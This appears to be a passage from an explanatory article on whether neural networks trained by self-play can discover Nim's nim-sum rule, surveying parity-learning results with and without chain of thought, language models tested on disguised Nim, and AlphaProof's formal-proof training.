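In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis suggest two ways to change that. One is a hybrid system that joins a neural network to a symbolic module built for logical operations such as XOR. The other is to let the program take "meta-actions", actions outside the game. Between moves, it could write out a calculation, consult an external memory or call a ready-made solver for part of the problem. They built neither system, and they expect the hard part to be getting a program to learn when and how to use meta-actions.

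Some press coverage of the study went further and concluded that self-play training is unsuited to mathematics. But mathematicians write down intermediate results, so whether that conclusion holds also depends on what a learner can do when it can write down its own.

### How much a calculator would give away

A program that could compute the nim-sum in one operation would only have to learn to leave its opponent a nim-sum of zero. A program that could only XOR two numbers at a time would have more to learn. With seven heaps, computing the nim-sum takes six XORs. If the program did six XORs, each on two numbers picked at random from the heap sizes and its earlier results, it would end with the nim-sum about once in 61,000 attempts. With one attempt for each of the roughly 800,000 positions in the study's seven-heap training, that would happen about 13 times. The program would still have to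 learn that this number was useful.

The operation a learner needs also depends on the game. In Wythoff's game, which is impartial too, players may take counters from one heap or the same number from both, and the winning rule doesn't use XOR. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* describes putting the winning rules for Nim and Wythoff's game into a network's weights by hand. Nim's rule could be written as a small arithmetic circuit, but Wythoff's game needed a stored entry for every position.

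### Why small steps are easier

Take the string 10110110 and keep a running parity while reading from left to right:

| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity so far | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When a learner writes out the running parity of a bit string, each entry after the first is the XOR of the previous entry and the new bit. XOR has four cases (0 and 0 give 0, 0 and 1 give 1, 1 and 0 give 1, 1 and 1 give 0), which are enough for a string of any length. A learner that gives the final parity without writing intermediate steps has to fit 256 different eight-bit strings.

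A learner that writes down each step still has to find out which two symbols to combine, but the examples now contain a strong signal. We can see it by writing each 0 as 1 and each 1 as -1, which turns XOR into multiplication, and then multiplying the correct result of a step by two symbols that might have produced it. For the right pair, the product is always 1, so the sum over 100,000 random examples is 100,000. For a wrong pair, 1 and -1 are equally likely, so the sum is typically within a few hundred of zero.

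The learner also has far fewer possibilities to compare, because a 64-bit string contains 2,016 pairs of bits but about 1.8 quintillion sets of 32 bits.

### Training with the correct steps

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) gives a proof based on this signal. A *chain of thought* is the series of intermediate steps that a model generates before its answer. The paper's one-layer transformer had to find the parity of a secret subset of bits by combining them in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until one bit remained. With 32 relevant bits, this takes 31 XORs in five rounds.

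A single gradient update can provably be enough if the training data include the correct result of every step and the network is given the correct earlier steps while it learns each later one. The number of examples must grow slightly faster than the square of the number of bits.

Their experiments used 100,000 strings of 64 bits and compared four kinds of training. With 32 relevant bits, the results were:

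| What the network learned from | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The final answer only | No progress |
| Every step's correct result, while building on its own earlier steps | Some steps improved, but the final answer did not |
| The same, with later steps blanked out until the earlier ones were informative | Solved |
| Every step's correct result, while seeing the correct earlier steps | Solved |

The network in the first row also passed its output back through itself 31 times, so it had plenty of steps for intermediate work. It failed because its training gave no guidance on what to compute in those steps. A Nim program with a scratchpad could fail for the same reason.

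Kim and Suzuki also made the task easier by building the XOR of two symbols into the network, so training only had to find which symbols to combine. Their theorems concern only the parity of a secret subset of the bits, whereas *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) covers the parity of all the bits. It gives a favourable guarantee for learning with chain of thought and a much weaker one for learning without it.

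Intermediate steps can also help when some labels are wrong. According to *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), researchers believe large parities are hard to learn from final answers if even a small fixed share of those answers is wrong. The fastest known algorithm takes time nearly exponential in the number of bits. Access to the steps makes the problem tractable, although mistakes in the steps can carry through to the final answer.

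### Training with results only

Self-play in Nim supplies no correct steps. The program learns only who won.

Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently*, compared two kinds of reward for a transformer that generates its own steps. With a reward for each correct step, the transformer can learn a secret parity in one update. Each step is scored against the model's own previous step, so an early mistake doesn't spoil the feedback on later ones. They proved that with a reward for the final answer alone, the gradient contains almost no information about which parity is the target. This bound is the same as the one for networks that answer directly, and it also doesn't cover the parity of the whole string.

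Rewarding only the final answer can work if the model has already seen examples that include the intermediate steps. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, trained transformers to compute the parity of 50-bit strings. A quarter of the examples included the running parity after each bit, and the rest gave only the answer. After about ten million examples, the model's most likely response was still a guess without any steps, which was right half the time. Reinforcement learning then quickly raised its accuracy to 100 percent, even when only the final answer was rewarded.

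Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote out the steps in a quarter of its sampled responses and got those right. It guessed in the other three quarters and was right about half the time. Out of 100 responses, 25 were worked out and correct, and about 37 or 38 were lucky guesses. If the model trains only on its correct responses, worked answers make up 40 percent of them. After another round, the share is 57 percent. Each round doubles the odds of a worked answer, so the model soon writes out the steps almost every time.

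A quarter of the model's training examples showed the running parity, so the model did not have to learn to produce it without demonstrations. The Nim program starts with random weights and has no such examples.

In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a transformer has to follow a path through a graph. They proved that rewards for the final answer can teach it to follow the path one node at a time, provided that enough of the training examples need only a few steps. Without those examples, learning becomes infeasible.

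*Learn Your Own Thoughts* does something similar for parity. Gatmiry, Ghosh and colleagues gave a small transformer strings of 20 bits, ten of which counted towards the answer. In the first phase of training, only the first bit varied. Each later phase let one more bit vary and gave the network room for one more intermediate result, a list of numbers with no prescribed meaning. The training data included the correct final answers but not the correct intermediate steps.

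The network that could write out intermediate results stayed close to perfect through all 20 phases. A second network followed the same schedule but could not write out intermediate results, and its accuracy fell steadily as the number of bits increased. A third, trained directly on the full problem, never did better than chance.

Self-play in Nim might follow a similar schedule, since positions near the end of the game are easy. But Gatmiry and colleagues chose the order of the phases themselves, and all their labels were correct. Their method also depends on the network retaining what it learned in earlier phases. In a graph task, they tried a form of training that needed less computation because it updated the network using only its last few intermediate results. Accuracy was 51 percent, about chance, when training moved on after each stage, and 97.4 percent when training returned to earlier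 stages where the network's performance had begun to slip. The Nim program had no check for this kind of loss.

### Language models playing Nim

Current language models routinely write out steps before they answer. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) tested nine of them on Nim with heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7. The same heaps remain after the winning first move in the study's five-heap game, but Rada and Lisý used the version in which whoever takes the last counter loses.

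Each model played 100 games against each of three opponents: a random player, a tree search with 1,000 simulations per move, and a perfect player. The models moved first in half the games. The second player can force a win on this board, so 50 wins is the best possible score against the perfect player. Six of the nine models won 50. The table shows the three that did not and the three that Rada and Lisý put in their strongest group.

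| Wins out of 100 | Random player | Tree search | Perfect player |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 96 | 72 | 44 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 95 | 84 | 47 |
| GPT-5 mini | 88 | 68 | 49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 86 | 50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 99 | 94 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 50 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro produced about 700 tokens (words or parts of words) per move, and GPT-5 nano produced about 11,700.

A perfect score here does not prove expert play in the Nim study's sense. The board has only 384 positions, and a model that makes no mistakes against the perfect player has to find winning moves only in positions reached by one move from a lost position. GPT-5 mini lost only one winnable game against the perfect player but lost 12 games to the random player. Four other models lost none to the random player. GPT-5 mini probably made mistakes in positions that good play rarely reaches.

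Nim was also easier for these models than games with no short formula. GPT-5.4, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each lost all ten of their Connect Four games against a tree search, after about ten moves on average. Rada and Lisý think applying a known formula may be easier for current models than working out threats on a board.

The formula has been in print since 1901, so the models could have learned it from their training text. To see how much the models relied on memory, Rada and Lisý disguised the game. Players dimmed light bulbs in one version, added stones until the heaps reached a target size in another, and moved characters across a grid to safety in a third. The scores changed little. The models did worst when adding stones, where the lowest score was still 91.7 percent of moves correct.

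The models usually recognized the disguised game as Nim. In the version with added stones, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 mentioned Nim by name in 76 and 71 percent of their reasoning summaries, and the other models did so in at least 89 percent. A model can also use the nim-sum without mentioning Nim. Rada and Lisý take the strong play of GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 as a sign of reasoning during the game, but they acknowledge that the disguises don't cleanly separate reasoning from recall. The experiment shows that language models can carry out the rule, but it gives no evidence that any of them discovered it.

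There is little other testing of this kind. *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) introduced MetaNIM Arena, which tests language models on Nim and four other impartial games, including Chomp and Kayles. The paper lists a mathematical strategy for each game, so models could be recalling published strategies there too. Testing whether a model can discover a strategy itself would require a game with no published solution.

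### AlphaProof and research mathematics

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which the company described in *Nature* in 2025, is strong evidence that AlphaZero-style training can work for mathematics. It applies that training to Lean, the proof-checking language that Riis used for his theorems about Nim. A position is a statement that still has to be proved, and a move is a step of the proof.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes two innovations behind AlphaProof. The first is automated formalization, which translates ordinary mathematical problems into formal statements and gave AlphaProof about 80 million problems to practise on. The second is extra training for a single hard problem, in which AlphaProof practises on variants of the problem before it attempts the original. AlphaProof solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest one,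 and contributed to the first medal-level performance by an AI system at the competition.

| | Nim program | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | A network pretrained on code and mathematical text |
| Output | A move | A proof written in Lean |
| Feedback | Who won the game | Lean's check of every step |
| Practice | Games from one starting board | About 80 million problems, plus variants of the one to be solved |

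AlphaProof gets more reliable feedback than a learner trained on Nim games, and this matters a great deal. Any proof that Lean accepts is correct, however AlphaProof found it, while the result of a Nim game can be the wrong label for a position.

A formal proof can also include intermediate results. A program writing in Lean can define the nim-sum, prove a fact about it and use that fact later. Bouton's argument covers any number of heaps in two short steps, and following it doesn't require seeing the parity of 49 counters at a glance. A network that is bad at computing parity directly can therefore still prove theorems about parity.

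By late 2026, AI systems had gone well beyond competition problems. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on November 23. This algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs concern a matrix's permanent, which is the determinant with all its minus signs changed to plus. They show that computing the permanent over ordinary numbers takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows faster than any power of the matrix's size. Both proofs have versions that Lean can check. The failure on seven heaps of Nim clearly doesn't set a limit on AI mathematics in general, but these proofs are not evidence for AlphaZero's method in particular.

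Zhou and Riis's narrower point still holds. AlphaProof began with a network trained on human mathematics, and the language models' training data almost certainly included text about Nim. The transformers that learned parity were given correct steps, worked examples or a carefully ordered set of correct answers. Nobody has yet shown that a learner given only the rules of Nim and the results of its own games can discover the nim-sum, with or without a scratchpad.
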